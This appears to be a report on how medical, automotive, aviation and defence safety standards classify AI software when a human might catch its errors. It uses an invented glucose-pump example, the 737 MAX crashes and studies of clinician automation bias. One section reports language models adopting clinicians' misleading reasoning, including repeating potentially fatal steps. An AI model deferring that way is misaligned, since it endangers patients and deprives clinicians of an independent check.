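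*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses the same kind of assumption. It calculates the risk without any safety measure by setting the probability of the hazardous behaviour to 1, so that the behaviour happens every time the relevant traffic situation occurs. The risk then depends on how often that situation arises and what the consequences are.

### The second edition of IEC 62304

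Classes A, B and C still apply, but a future edition may replace them. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes a draft with two levels. Level I roughly corresponds to class A, and Level II combines B and C.

IEC's *Health software* project record shows the new edition reached the committee-draft stage in April 2025. In July 2026, the Johner Institute reported that the working group had received just under 1,500 comments and was preparing a second committee draft. The institute did not expect a final draft before 2028, which could push publication to 2029. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), a software company's guide updated in October, still describes the edition as a draft that nobody can use to claim conformity.

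The change could remove most of the effect that human checks have on classification. According to IntuitionLabs, IEC's design specification reserves Level I for software that, in a preliminary risk analysis, cannot contribute to a hazardous situation. A glucose display can contribute to an overdose even if the patient is careful. If IEC keeps that wording, the display will be in Level II with the pump, regardless of how many finger-prick tests the patient does to check its readings.

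The proposal may still change, and the old distinction between classes B and C might return in another form. The Johner Institute reports that a German committee is discussing whether manufacturers could in effect keep those classes within Level II. The new edition also would not establish how well a model works. The draft's scope includes software with AI but excludes data quality and the validation of AI's "emergent characteristics", according to *Medical device software*, the page on the draft from the British standards body BSI.

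### MIL-STD-882E: severity and control side by side

The Department of Defense uses a different method in MIL-STD-882E. The standard states that the probability of a single software function failing is difficult to determine at best and cannot be based on historical data. Analysts therefore combine the severity of the accident with a software control category, which grades how much authority the software has. The result is a software criticality index from 1, which requires the most safety work, to 5, which requires none.

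| Control category | Role of the software | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no planned way to detect a failure and step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information that an operator must act on immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
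| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions; either way, redundant independent safeguards exist | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator does not have to act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over safety-significant hardware and provides no safety-significant information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

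A human check changes the category (the row) but not the severity (the column). For a catastrophic hazard, the index runs 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 from the top row to the bottom. An unattended pump is in category 1, with an index of 1. On a ward where a nurse can stop the flow, the pump moves to category 2, but its index is still 1. Supervision therefore doesn't reduce the safety work when the failure could kill. It would reduce the work by one step if the worst accident were only critical.

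The low-glucose alert also has an index of 1, even though it only gives advice. The patient must act on it immediately, which puts it in category 2, and a missed alert could be fatal. In its note on such displays, the Department of Defense assumes that the operator has no more time than it takes to respond, which explains why these displays rank alongside software that controls hardware.

The suggested mealtime dose is harder to classify. It looks like category 3 because the patient must complete the command. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) defines independent controllers in this category as those that receive data from different sources, make their own decisions, and act, fail and operate separately. A patient who relies on the phone's reading gets their data from the same model that suggested the dose.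 They meet this definition only if they have another source, such as a finger-prick meter.

Tran and colleagues wrote their method because they found little published advice on assigning control categories. They start every safety-significant function in category 1 and move it only when its design matches the description of a less autonomous category. The manufacturer therefore has to justify any credit for a human check, and a function that nobody has analysed stays in category 1.

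The display fits category 4. Its worst credible harm is a seizure from which the patient recovers, which the military scale probably ranks as marginal, so the index is 4. Severity also affects the choice of row, because category 3 refers to "safety-critical" information, a term the standard reserves for catastrophic and critical accidents, while category 4 refers to "safety-related" information. If the makers decided that a wrong number could kill, and the display had the redundant safeguards that category 3 requires, it would move one row up and two columns to the left, and its index would change from 4 to 2.

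The Department of Defense has a separate matrix for risk, in which a check can lower the probability of an accident. A catastrophic hazard is a high risk if it is frequent, and it remains at least a medium risk even if it is improbable, which generally means a probability below one in a million. Programs cannot use training or warnings to record the hazard as eliminated, and they should avoid relying on training, procedures and signs alone when the accident could be catastrophic or critical.

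### Controllability in cars

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, has a separate grade for what people can do about a failure. Analysts rate severity from S1 to S3, exposure (how often the relevant driving situation arises) from E1 to E4, and controllability from C1 to C3. Each factor also has a zero grade for cases that need no further rating. Controllability is the ability of the driver or other people to avoid the harm:

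- C1: at least 99% of them can avoid it.
- C2: at least 90% can.
- C3: fewer than 90% can.

The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, where D is the most demanding. Adding the ratings gives the same result as the standard's table: 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. If a potentially fatal failure can occur in everyday driving and few drivers could cope, the total is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, or ASIL D. If 99% of drivers could cope, the total is 8, or ASIL B, which is only two levels lower.

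Because the grades refer to percentages, manufacturers can test them. ISO 26262 accepts 20 valid trials that all succeed as evidence for C2, although this result only shows, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate is at least about 85%. At the same confidence, showing 90% would take 29 trials without a failure, and showing 99% would take 299.

Machinery has a comparable scheme in IEC 62061, a standard for machine control systems. According to *Inadequate Risk Analysis Might Jeopardize The Functional Safety of Modern Systems* (2018), analysts using the standard consider hazard avoidance alongside severity, the rate of occurrence and the probability of occurrence. As with cars, the chance of avoiding the hazard does not change the severity grade.

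### Crew response in civil aviation

In civil aviation, analysts grade the severity of a failure condition by its effect on the aircraft, the people aboard and the crew's ability to cope, so the human response is part of the grade. A minor condition calls for actions well within the crew's abilities. A major one significantly reduces safety margins or adds significantly to the crew's workload. In a hazardous condition, the workload or physical distress may be so great that nobody can rely on the crew to perform accurately. A catastrophic condition would usually destroy the aircraft and kill many people.

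Designers can take credit for a corrective action if the crew can carry it out in time and without exceptional skill or strength. This credit can lower the severity grade, which determines the permitted failure rate. For large passenger aircraft, the usual limit is about one failure per billion flight hours for a catastrophic condition and one per 100,000 for a major one. If analysts expect pilots to keep a failure from becoming catastrophic and limit it to a major condition, the system is allowed to fail 10,000 times as often. Boeing's wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond to a failure on the 737 MAX contributed to two fatal crashes.

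The aviation scheme has an advantage over the medical ones because it counts extra work for the crew as a harmful effect. A glucose device that woke its user with five false alarms a night would score poorly on such a scale even if no single alarm caused an injury.

In aviation, redundancy in the machine can also lower a function's development assurance level. Tran and colleagues describe guidelines that allow a drop of one level from the highest if the function consists of several redundant and independent functions.

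### The pump and the display under each scheme

The table below classifies the unattended pump and the display for the same error, an estimate 60 mg/dL too high. The entries under the car and aircraft schemes are analogies, because neither scheme applies to medical devices.

| Scheme | Where the human check counts | Pump | Display |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Probability of harm (P1 or P2) | Catastrophic severity, with no check before delivery | Serious severity, with a lower probability if patients check |
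| IEC 62304 | Control outside the software | Class C | Class C, or class A if checks make the risk acceptable |
| MIL-STD-882E | Control category | Catastrophic, category 1, index 1 | Marginal, category 4, index 4 |
| ISO 26262 | Controllability | S3, E4, C3: ASIL D | S2, E4, C1: ASIL A |
| Civil aviation | Severity of the failure condition | Catastrophic | Minor, if a finger-prick test is routine |

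The standards order their labels differently. The most demanding are class C in IEC 62304, level D in ISO 26262, and index 1 in MIL-STD-882E.

The controllability ratings take some interpretation. In the invented figures, 996 of 1,000 patients with the display avoid a seizure, which supports C1 if they do so by checking or by eating sugar. The pump is rated C3 because its patients are asleep and avoid a seizure only by luck, even though the number who avoid one, 950 of 1,000, would otherwise suggest C2.

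All five schemes classify the pump as highly dangerous. Their ratings of the display differ, mostly because of how far each scheme assumes the patient will catch errors.

### Should the class give credit for people?

There is a good case for basing the class on the worst credible harm, without lowering it because a person might catch the error. Manufacturers need a class early, before they can test whether anyone catches the errors. Users also vary, and manufacturers cannot choose them. A class that ignores the user stays valid when the device passes from a careful adult to a distracted teenager.

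A class based only on the severity of the seizure does not show how much harm people prevent. In the invented figures, the pump causes 50 seizures per 1,000 errors and the display causes 4, yet both get the same class. The class also gives the manufacturer no reason to improve the check. A prompt for a finger-prick test before every correction dose might prevent most of the remaining seizures, but the display would stay in the same class.

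Analysts who ignore human checks may also assume that people simply carry out the output, and so miss that people sometimes make matters worse. After the false reading of 50, for example, a patient who skipped a mealtime dose ended up with far higher glucose than the pump would have caused.

Grading the harm that remains after a competent response is closer to how people use the device. It also directs money towards functions like the unattended pump, where nobody can intervene. But the resulting class does not show how bad a failure becomes when nobody responds. A display whose errors never cause more than shakiness and one whose errors would kill without a finger-prick test could both be classed as "minor". If patients later stop doing the test because the sensor has always been right, the second display becomes far more dangerous, even though its software has not changed.

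The recall of Abbott glucose sensors that read falsely low makes it hard to assume that nearly everyone responds competently. A finger-prick test could have exposed the false readings, yet Abbott reported hundreds of serious injuries that may be linked to the fault. No rate can be calculated from these reports, because they do not count the patients who noticed a strange number and checked it. Low glucose also makes a competent response harder, because it causes confusion in the person who is supposed to respond.

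It seems safer to grade severity as if no person will catch the error, and to record the human check separately with the evidence for it. MIL-STD-882E and ISO 26262 come closest to this, but they merge the grades into a single result that hides the check. In ISO 26262, which grades severity, exposure and controllability, ASIL B can describe a potentially fatal failure that 99% of drivers can control (3 + 4 + 1) or a failure with lighter injuries that few can avoid (1 + 4 + 3). In MIL-STD-882E, an index of 3 can belong to purely advisory software whose errors could contribute to a death, or to fully autonomous software whose worst accident makes someone miss a few days of work.

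The makers of the glucose device could avoid this by keeping the separate grades next to the final class. The entry for the display would list "serious", the assumption that patients test their blood before correcting a high reading, and any evidence for that assumption. If new data showed that most patients no longer do this, the makers would know which assumption had failed and which classes depended on it.

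## When a human check can be relied on

A human check can be relied on only if it works when the model is wrong. The person needs enough time, information that does not come from the model, the skill to judge the output, the authority to reject it, and a workload that lets them pay attention. The check can fail if any of these is missing, so a manufacturer that claims a lower class on the basis of a human check needs evidence for all five.

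| Condition | How it can fail with the glucose device |
|---|---|
| Time | The patient is asleep while the pump adds insulin |
| Independent information | The patient judges a suggested dose by the reading on the same phone |
| Skill | A newly diagnosed patient does not realise that 170 is odd after a morning without food |
| Authority | A school nurse has instructions to give whatever dose the phone suggests |
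| Workload | The patient confirms hundreds of correct doses for every wrong one |

Under MIL-STD-882E, the time available to respond already affects the class. A display that demands immediate action, such as the low-glucose alert, is semi-autonomous and ranks well above ordinary advice. The Department of Defense also ranks five kinds of protective measures by effectiveness, placing warning devices fourth and training and procedures last. A manufacturer that relies on an alert and patient training is therefore using the two weakest kinds.

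A patient without independent information can check a dose carefully and still miss an error. Repeating the phone's calculation with the false reading of 170 also gives 1.5 units, which is the wrong dose even though the arithmetic is correct. A finger-prick test would expose the error, and symptoms might too, although some people who have had diabetes for many years no longer feel when their blood sugar is low.

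Authority to refuse helps little without a safe alternative. A ward nurse may have permission to stop an insulin pump but not to change its rate. Stopping it prevents an overdose, but a patient who then gets no insulin for hours can develop ketoacidosis.

Workload matters because errors are rare. Suppose the phone suggests four doses a day, or 1,460 a year, and one in 200 is dangerously wrong. The patient would have to do 1,460 finger-prick tests to find about seven errors, and few people would keep that up. Hospitals have long had a similar problem with drug-safety alerts. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites reviews in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts, and it names workload and repeated exposure as causes of alert fatigue. Many of the overrides were probably correct, since an alert can be irrelevant to the patient, but a clinician who dismisses alerts all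 day can easily dismiss an important one too.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two air crashes show the danger of a manufacturer lowering a severity class because it expects people to respond well. The software involved followed a fixed rule and did not use AI.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing compensated by adding the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which worked when pilots flew by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep, MCAS moved the stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS.

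The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing had classed unintended MCAS operation as "major", the second lowest of four severity classes. Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it at once without exceptional skill or strength, and follow a memorised procedure for a stabilizer that moves by itself. Guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, allowed such assumptions. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), adds that Boeing expected pilots to respond within three seconds.

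On October 29, 2018, one angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the other. As the aircraft left the ground, the captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall. The speed and altitude displays on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed, and alerts appeared. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS, an automatic flight control system, pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew raised it with switches that move the stabilizer, but about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and all 189 people on board died. On March 10, 2019, a false value from one sensor set off the same sequence on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing all 157 people on board.

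The single false sensor value therefore caused both the automatic action and the warnings that made that action harder to understand. The NTSB found that the combination of alerts did not prompt either accident crew to carry out the memorised procedure when MCAS first activated.

According to KNKT, the Lion Air captain pulled back on the control column within two seconds of the first activation, faster than Boeing had assumed. But the crew did not consistently use the switches to remove all the force on the column, and they never recognised the problem as one the memorised procedure covered. Eventually the first officer was pulling with 103 pounds of force, while US rules allow for 75 in a short two-handed effort. Another crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft on the previous flight, but they needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand it and had help from an off-duty pilot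 in the cockpit, who pointed out that the aircraft was diving.

After that crew's success, the captain reported the speed and altitude alerts but not the shaking column or the runaway stabilizer, so the engineers had less information before the next flight. Patients who catch a wrong glucose reading may also carry on without telling the manufacturer.

Boeing had tested the pilots' response in a simulator, but the test left out most of what made the real failure confusing. The engineers moved the stabilizer directly instead of feeding in a false sensor value, so none of the other warnings appeared. They also simulated only 0.6 degrees of movement, although MCAS could command up to 2.5. Boeing's pilots discussed repeated activation and considered it no worse than a single activation, because they assumed a crew would fully correct each movement.

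The low class then made the mistake harder to find. KNKT explains that Boeing had to carry out a failure modes and effects analysis and a fault tree (a diagram of the combinations of faults that lead to an accident) only for "hazardous" or "catastrophic" conditions. The failure modes and effects analysis could have revealed the dependence on a single sensor. Boeing's confidence in the pilots had led to the low class, and so removed the requirement for the analysis most likely to cast doubt on that confidence. KNKT also found shortcomings in maintenance, crew training and fault reporting, so the class was not the only cause.

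A falsely high glucose estimate would have a similar double effect, since it would drive the pump and silence the low-glucose alert, leaving the patient with no warning where the pilots had too many. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure when they assume that pilots will respond promptly and correctly. For the glucose device, that means feeding a false sensor signal into the whole system, with a simulated patient, and watching what users do. Showing volunteers a wrong number and asking if they notice it would repeat Boeing's mistake of testing one effect of a failure without the others.

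### How often clinicians catch a wrong output

A manufacturer can measure the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that people correct in time. The invented device has no published figures, but researchers have studied how clinicians respond to wrong AI advice, sometimes by planting the errors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one such trial, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

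| Measure | Correct advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These are averages over all six cases. If only the three flawed recommendations lowered the scores, the loss on those cases was about twice as large, or 28 points for diagnostic reasoning. But no group worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from lacking good advice rather than following bad advice. The same uncertainty affects *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, in which clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not.

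*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of radiography, found that incorrect AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

People may accept bad advice even when they trust it less. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The study contrasts this with earlier research on 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI overall. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated output, appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are held accountable. A manufacturer therefore cannot safely assume that users will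 catch errors at the rate measured for a different device.

Time pressure may make mistakes larger without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists used AI help to estimate whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. They switched to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those switches replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. These wrong switches occurred in about 7% of assessments both with and without time pressure, but the estimates were further from the truth under time pressure.

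#### Errors the AI made by itself

Other researchers recorded how people responded to mistakes the AI made without tampering. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources and could revise their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but when a physician was right at first and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer 64.6% of the time (31 of 48 decisions).

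That figure leaves out the decisions in which the physician was also wrong at first, so it is not a catch rate. The published counts imply that there were 44 of these and that none ended with the right answer. The physicians therefore gave a correct final answer in only 31 (34%) of the 92 decisions in which the model was wrong.

The catch rate was even lower in a trial with pathologists reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted observations, and the pathologists reached the correct diagnosis in 26 of those 120. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a deployment in ordinary clinical work in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations ended up in the final clinical documentation.

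| Source | Setting | Wrong outputs | Not carried through | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | Dermatology questions | 92 | 31 | 34% |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | Lung pathology | 120 | 26 | 22% |
| Chen and colleagues, citing a deployment | Clinical documentation | 115 | 48 | 42% |

All three are far below the 90% that ISO 26262, the car safety standard, requires for its middle grade of controllability. On that scale, these checks would get the same grade as no check. The comparison is rough, because a diagnosis is a single judgement, while a patient with a wrong glucose reading may get several chances to notice. Participants in an experiment also know that no patient is at risk and may take less care. Even so, a manufacturer that assumes 90% without testing is assuming much more than these clinicians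 achieved.

#### Experience helps, but not enough

More experienced clinicians resist wrong advice better. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* reports an automation-bias index for the diagnosis of ear infections, in which values above 1 mean that the AI makes people more likely to choose the wrong diagnosis. The index was 1.4 for medical students, 1.2 for physicians with up to five years of experience, 1.1 for those with six to ten, and 0.9 for those with eleven or more.

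*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an older mammography experiment in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced readers rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. For inexperienced readers, it fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

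A glucose sensor that has been right for months builds trust in the same way. Patients who managed their diabetes with finger-prick tests for years may be better at doubting it than those who have only used a sensor, so a manufacturer should test both groups.

### Why people and models fail together

The catch rate can't be estimated just from how accurate clinicians are on their own. A physician who is right 70% of the time will catch about 70% of the model's errors only if the physician's mistakes are unrelated to the model's and the physician never gives way to wrong advice.

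In the dermatology study, the physicians' and the model's mistakes were clearly related. The physicians were wrong in 215 of 736 decisions before they saw the model's answer, and the model was wrong in 92. If the errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in about 27 decisions (215 × 92 ÷ 736), but the counts from Chanda and colleagues show that both were wrong in 44. The physicians' unaided error rate was 27% when the model was right and 48% when it was wrong. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because these numbers are small and several physicians answered some of the same questions.

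The lung pathology trial supports the same conclusion. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 observations, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's error in 93 of them, so the check missed 78% of the model's errors. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. In the other 12, the pathologist gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. Automation bias looks negligible because those 12 cases are only 0.2% of all observations. But even if nobody had switched to a wrong AI answer, the pathologists would have caught only 38 of the 120 errors, or 32%.

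The likely reason is that some cases, such as an unusual disease or a poor image, can mislead both the physician and the model. With the glucose device, a fast fall in glucose after exercise is hard for both the patient and the model to detect. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, which lags behind blood glucose, so the estimate is too high just as low glucose begins to impair the patient's judgement.

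#### When the clinician misleads the model

The mistake can also start with the clinician. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published hospital cases to 21 configurations of eight language models. Each configuration first analysed a case alone, then received it again with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to carry out its own analysis.

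When the clinician's list of possible diagnoses left out the right one, the rate at which the models included it fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The drop ranged from 29.8 points for GPT-4o to almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro. Good reasoning from an expert raised that rate by 20.4 points, partly because the models repeated what the expert had written.

The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Of the misleading next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% in at least one of 20 runs, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11.1%. Adding a statement that the clinician was not confident restored most of the lost accuracy in the three models tested this way, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most harmful steps.

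A similar pattern appeared in a randomized trial in which real clinicians used an AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, examined a sample of 58 cases. The AI's diagnoses included all three of the clinician's in 3% of cases when it answered first, and in 48% when it had already seen the clinician's answer. A clinician who takes such agreement as confirmation may be relying on an AI that has repeated their own opinion.

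Patients could also give the glucose device wrong information. Suppose a patient has to enter the size of a meal on the phone and enters twice the true amount of carbohydrate. The suggested dose is then too large, but the patient confirms it because it is about what they expect. This could happen even if the model's glucose estimate were perfect.

### What happens after someone objects

Catching an error does not by itself make the patient safe. Chen and colleagues presented real hospital admissions and written cases to AI systems in stages, and the systems had to recommend tests, treatment and discharge using only the information available at each stage. The researchers then had the same system continue from the first significant error in a case with different feedback. Physicians rated the results for 150 of these errors without knowing how each error had been handled.

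| Result | After a bare rejection | After a detailed correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original error resolved at the next stage | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Error resolved and the next decision defensible and safe | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| New, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem within two stages | 19.7% | 30.2% |

A bare rejection told the system only to reconsider. A detailed correction stated the problem, the right action and the reason, and it worked equally well as a structured list or as ordinary prose. But a new problem followed a detailed correction more often than a bare rejection. The researchers suspect that the systems kept relying on a correction after new test results had made it out of date. After a detailed correction, only 39.6% of errors ended in a safe recovery, meaning a resolved error, a defensible decision and no new unsafe problem within two stages.

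The study measures how AI systems respond to corrections, not how often a busy clinician would notice the error or write a correction that good. Clinicians may not agree on what needs correcting. When ten annotators with clinical backgrounds judged whether the same 50 errors could cause moderate or severe harm, their agreement was only slightly better than chance. A person who reviews only what the system proposes can also easily miss an omission, and leaving out an urgent action was the most common type of failure in the hospital cases.

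For the glucose device, stopping the pump is like a bare rejection, because the estimate is still wrong when the pump restarts. A finger-prick value that recalibrates the model is more like a detailed correction, but it can go out of date. If the patient takes the test while their glucose is changing quickly, the adjustment may be right at first and wrong an hour later.

### Can designers make the check stronger?

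Supporters of human checks can reply that these results reflect poor design. People might catch more errors if they had to form their own judgement first, if a second reader looked at the case, or if they could see the underlying data. Researchers have tried versions of all three, with mixed results.

#### Judging first

People seem to defer more to an AI when they see its answer before forming their own. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research that found this effect among physicians as well as laypeople. But judging first does not fully prevent deference. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, every physician recorded an answer before seeing the model's, and they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that the model contradicted.

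In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 70 clinicians scored 75% for overall accuracy with conventional resources, 82% when they made their own judgment before seeing the AI's and 85% when they saw the AI's first. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, although clinicians who saw the AI's judgment first did better on final diagnoses and next steps. The AI scored well by itself, so deferring to it usually helped. The trial therefore provides little evidence about which order is better when the AI is wrong, which is the case that matters for a safety class.

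Clinicians and models can influence each other, so it is probably safest for both to answer before either sees the other's view. For models that agree too readily, Lopez and colleagues recommend having the model answer before the clinician enters any reasoning. Similarly, the phone could ask the patient to guess their glucose before it shows the reading. A large gap between the guess and the reading would be a reason to do a finger-prick test. These checks don't help with the pump at night, when nobody is available to answer.

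#### Adding a second reader

The second reader can be another AI model. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the trial tested the two aids together, the traffic light's separate effect is unknown.

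A second human reader may add less than expected, because two people can miss the same hard cases. If two readers each catch 34% of errors and fail independently, together they catch 56% (1 − 0.66²). If they always miss the same errors, they still catch only 34%. The off-duty pilot on the earlier Lion Air flight is an encouraging example of a second check, but he had a different view of the problem because he was watching the aircraft's behaviour while the crew dealt with the alerts.

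A human check can also make results worse when the AI is better than the person, according to research reported in Medical Economics, a trade magazine. A patient who distrusts every reading might reject good doses and spend more time with high glucose.

#### Showing the underlying data

Explanations of the AI's answers have helped less than hoped. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In the radiography study, heatmaps that marked the parts of an image that led to the AI's answer tended to make users less sure of their diagnosis.

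Cited sources can help or harm a physician's judgment. In the dermatology study, physicians who were initially wrong adopted the model's correct answer 76.9% of the time when they thought a source supported it, and 34.0% otherwise. When the model was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions if no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supportive sources at random, so harder questions may explain some of this gap. The result still suggests that evidence the model selects can make a wrong answer more convincing.

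Raw data help most when they come from a different source than the estimate. If the phone showed the sensor's electrical signal next to the estimate, the patient probably couldn't interpret it, and a faulty sensor would corrupt both. A finger-prick meter avoids both problems, but to count it as a safeguard, the makers would need to show how often patients use it when the estimate is wrong, including at night.

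## Which class the shared model takes

The display, the alert, the suggested dose and the pump all depend on the glucose model, while a finger-prick meter does not. An estimate that is too high is "serious" for the display and "catastrophic" for the pump, but there is only one model to build and test. By default, a component takes the most severe class among the functions it can affect, so the glucose model takes the pump's class.

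### The highest-class rule

Under IEC 62304, manufacturers divide a software system into software items. The 2015 amendment defines an item as any identifiable part of a computer program, including its control data. This definition seems broad enough to cover a trained model and its learned parameters.

An item normally inherits the class of the larger item that contains it. Team-NB's *Frequently Asked Questions related to the Implementation of EN 62304:2006* (2013), a guide by device makers and European certification bodies, explains that an item can take a lower class if the manufacturer documents why it cannot contribute to hazards of the same severity. The Johner Institute notes that the whole system takes the highest class of any of its components, and that everything is class C if the manufacturer assigns no classes.

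A manufacturer that wants different classes within one system has to segregate the items, which means preventing them from influencing each other in unintended ways. According to Team-NB, the less critical code must not be able to alter safety-related data, stop safety functions from running on time, or corrupt the memory and processor they share. The 2015 amendment gives the example of running items on different processors with no shared resources, but it allows other effective methods.

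Segregation that is adequate for one kind of fault can be too weak for another. In an example from the Johner Institute, one component calculates a radiation dose and a second reviews the value before accepting it. If both run on the same processor, they are separate enough to protect against a mistake in the calculation, but not against the first sending a value that makes the second crash.

Suppose the glucose model and the pump's control software run on a processor inside the pump, and the phone receives each estimate by radio. The phone's display code cannot change the estimate. But the phone also sends confirmed mealtime doses to the pump, so a fault in the display code could overwrite a dose in the phone's memory. The display code can take a lower class than the dose code only if the makers prevent this and test that the protection works. They could, for instance, give the dose code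 its own protected memory.

Even perfect segregation does not make the display harmless. IEC (2006) counts misleading information that could lead to inappropriate treatment as an indirect cause of a hazard. The classes might therefore be:

| Software item | How it can contribute to harm | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose model | Sends a wrong estimate to every function | C |
| Pump control | Delivers too much insulin to a sleeping patient | C |
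| Mealtime dose calculator | Suggests an overdose that the patient confirms | C |
| Low-glucose alert | Stays silent during a severe low | C |
| Display of the current reading | Shows a number that leads the patient to inject | C, or A if finger-prick tests make the risk acceptable |
| Background picture | None, if its faults cannot spread | A |

Segregation cannot lower the model's own class because it blocks only unintended influence, and the pump uses the model's estimate by design. A model on an isolated processor would still send 170 when the true glucose is 110, and the pump would still act on that value.

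Segregation may also save little work. The Johner Institute considers many debates about class B or C of little use, because professional developers would do the detailed design and unit testing anyway. It recommends developing all the software to satisfy class C. If the second edition of IEC 62304 merges classes B and C, as the draft described by NSF does, segregation will save work only for code that can drop to the lowest level.

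### The same rule in aircraft, cars and weapons

Aviation engineers also start from functions. FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* has them identify failure conditions by considering the functions of the aircraft, then its systems, and then its equipment. According to EASA, the European regulator, the safety objective for a failure condition translates into a level of confidence in the development process, called a development assurance level. Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained* describes separate levels for functions and the items that implement them. An item that serves several functions normally takes the level for the most severe failure it can contribute to, unless redundancy lowers that level.

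The car industry's equivalent of segregation is freedom from interference. TASKING's *Freedom from Interference* (2021) quotes ISO 26262, which defines it as the "absence of cascading failures between two or more elements" that could violate a safety requirement. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guide from the German electrical industry association, compares software without this protection to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. One element can interfere with another through memory, timing or communication. A wrong glucose estimate that leads the pump to overdose a patient would be a cascading failure through communication.

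Elements can still interfere with each other when all of them are given the highest level. Electronic Design's *Protect Software Components From Interference In ISO 26262 Systems* points out that a component can interfere with another at the same level or a lower one.

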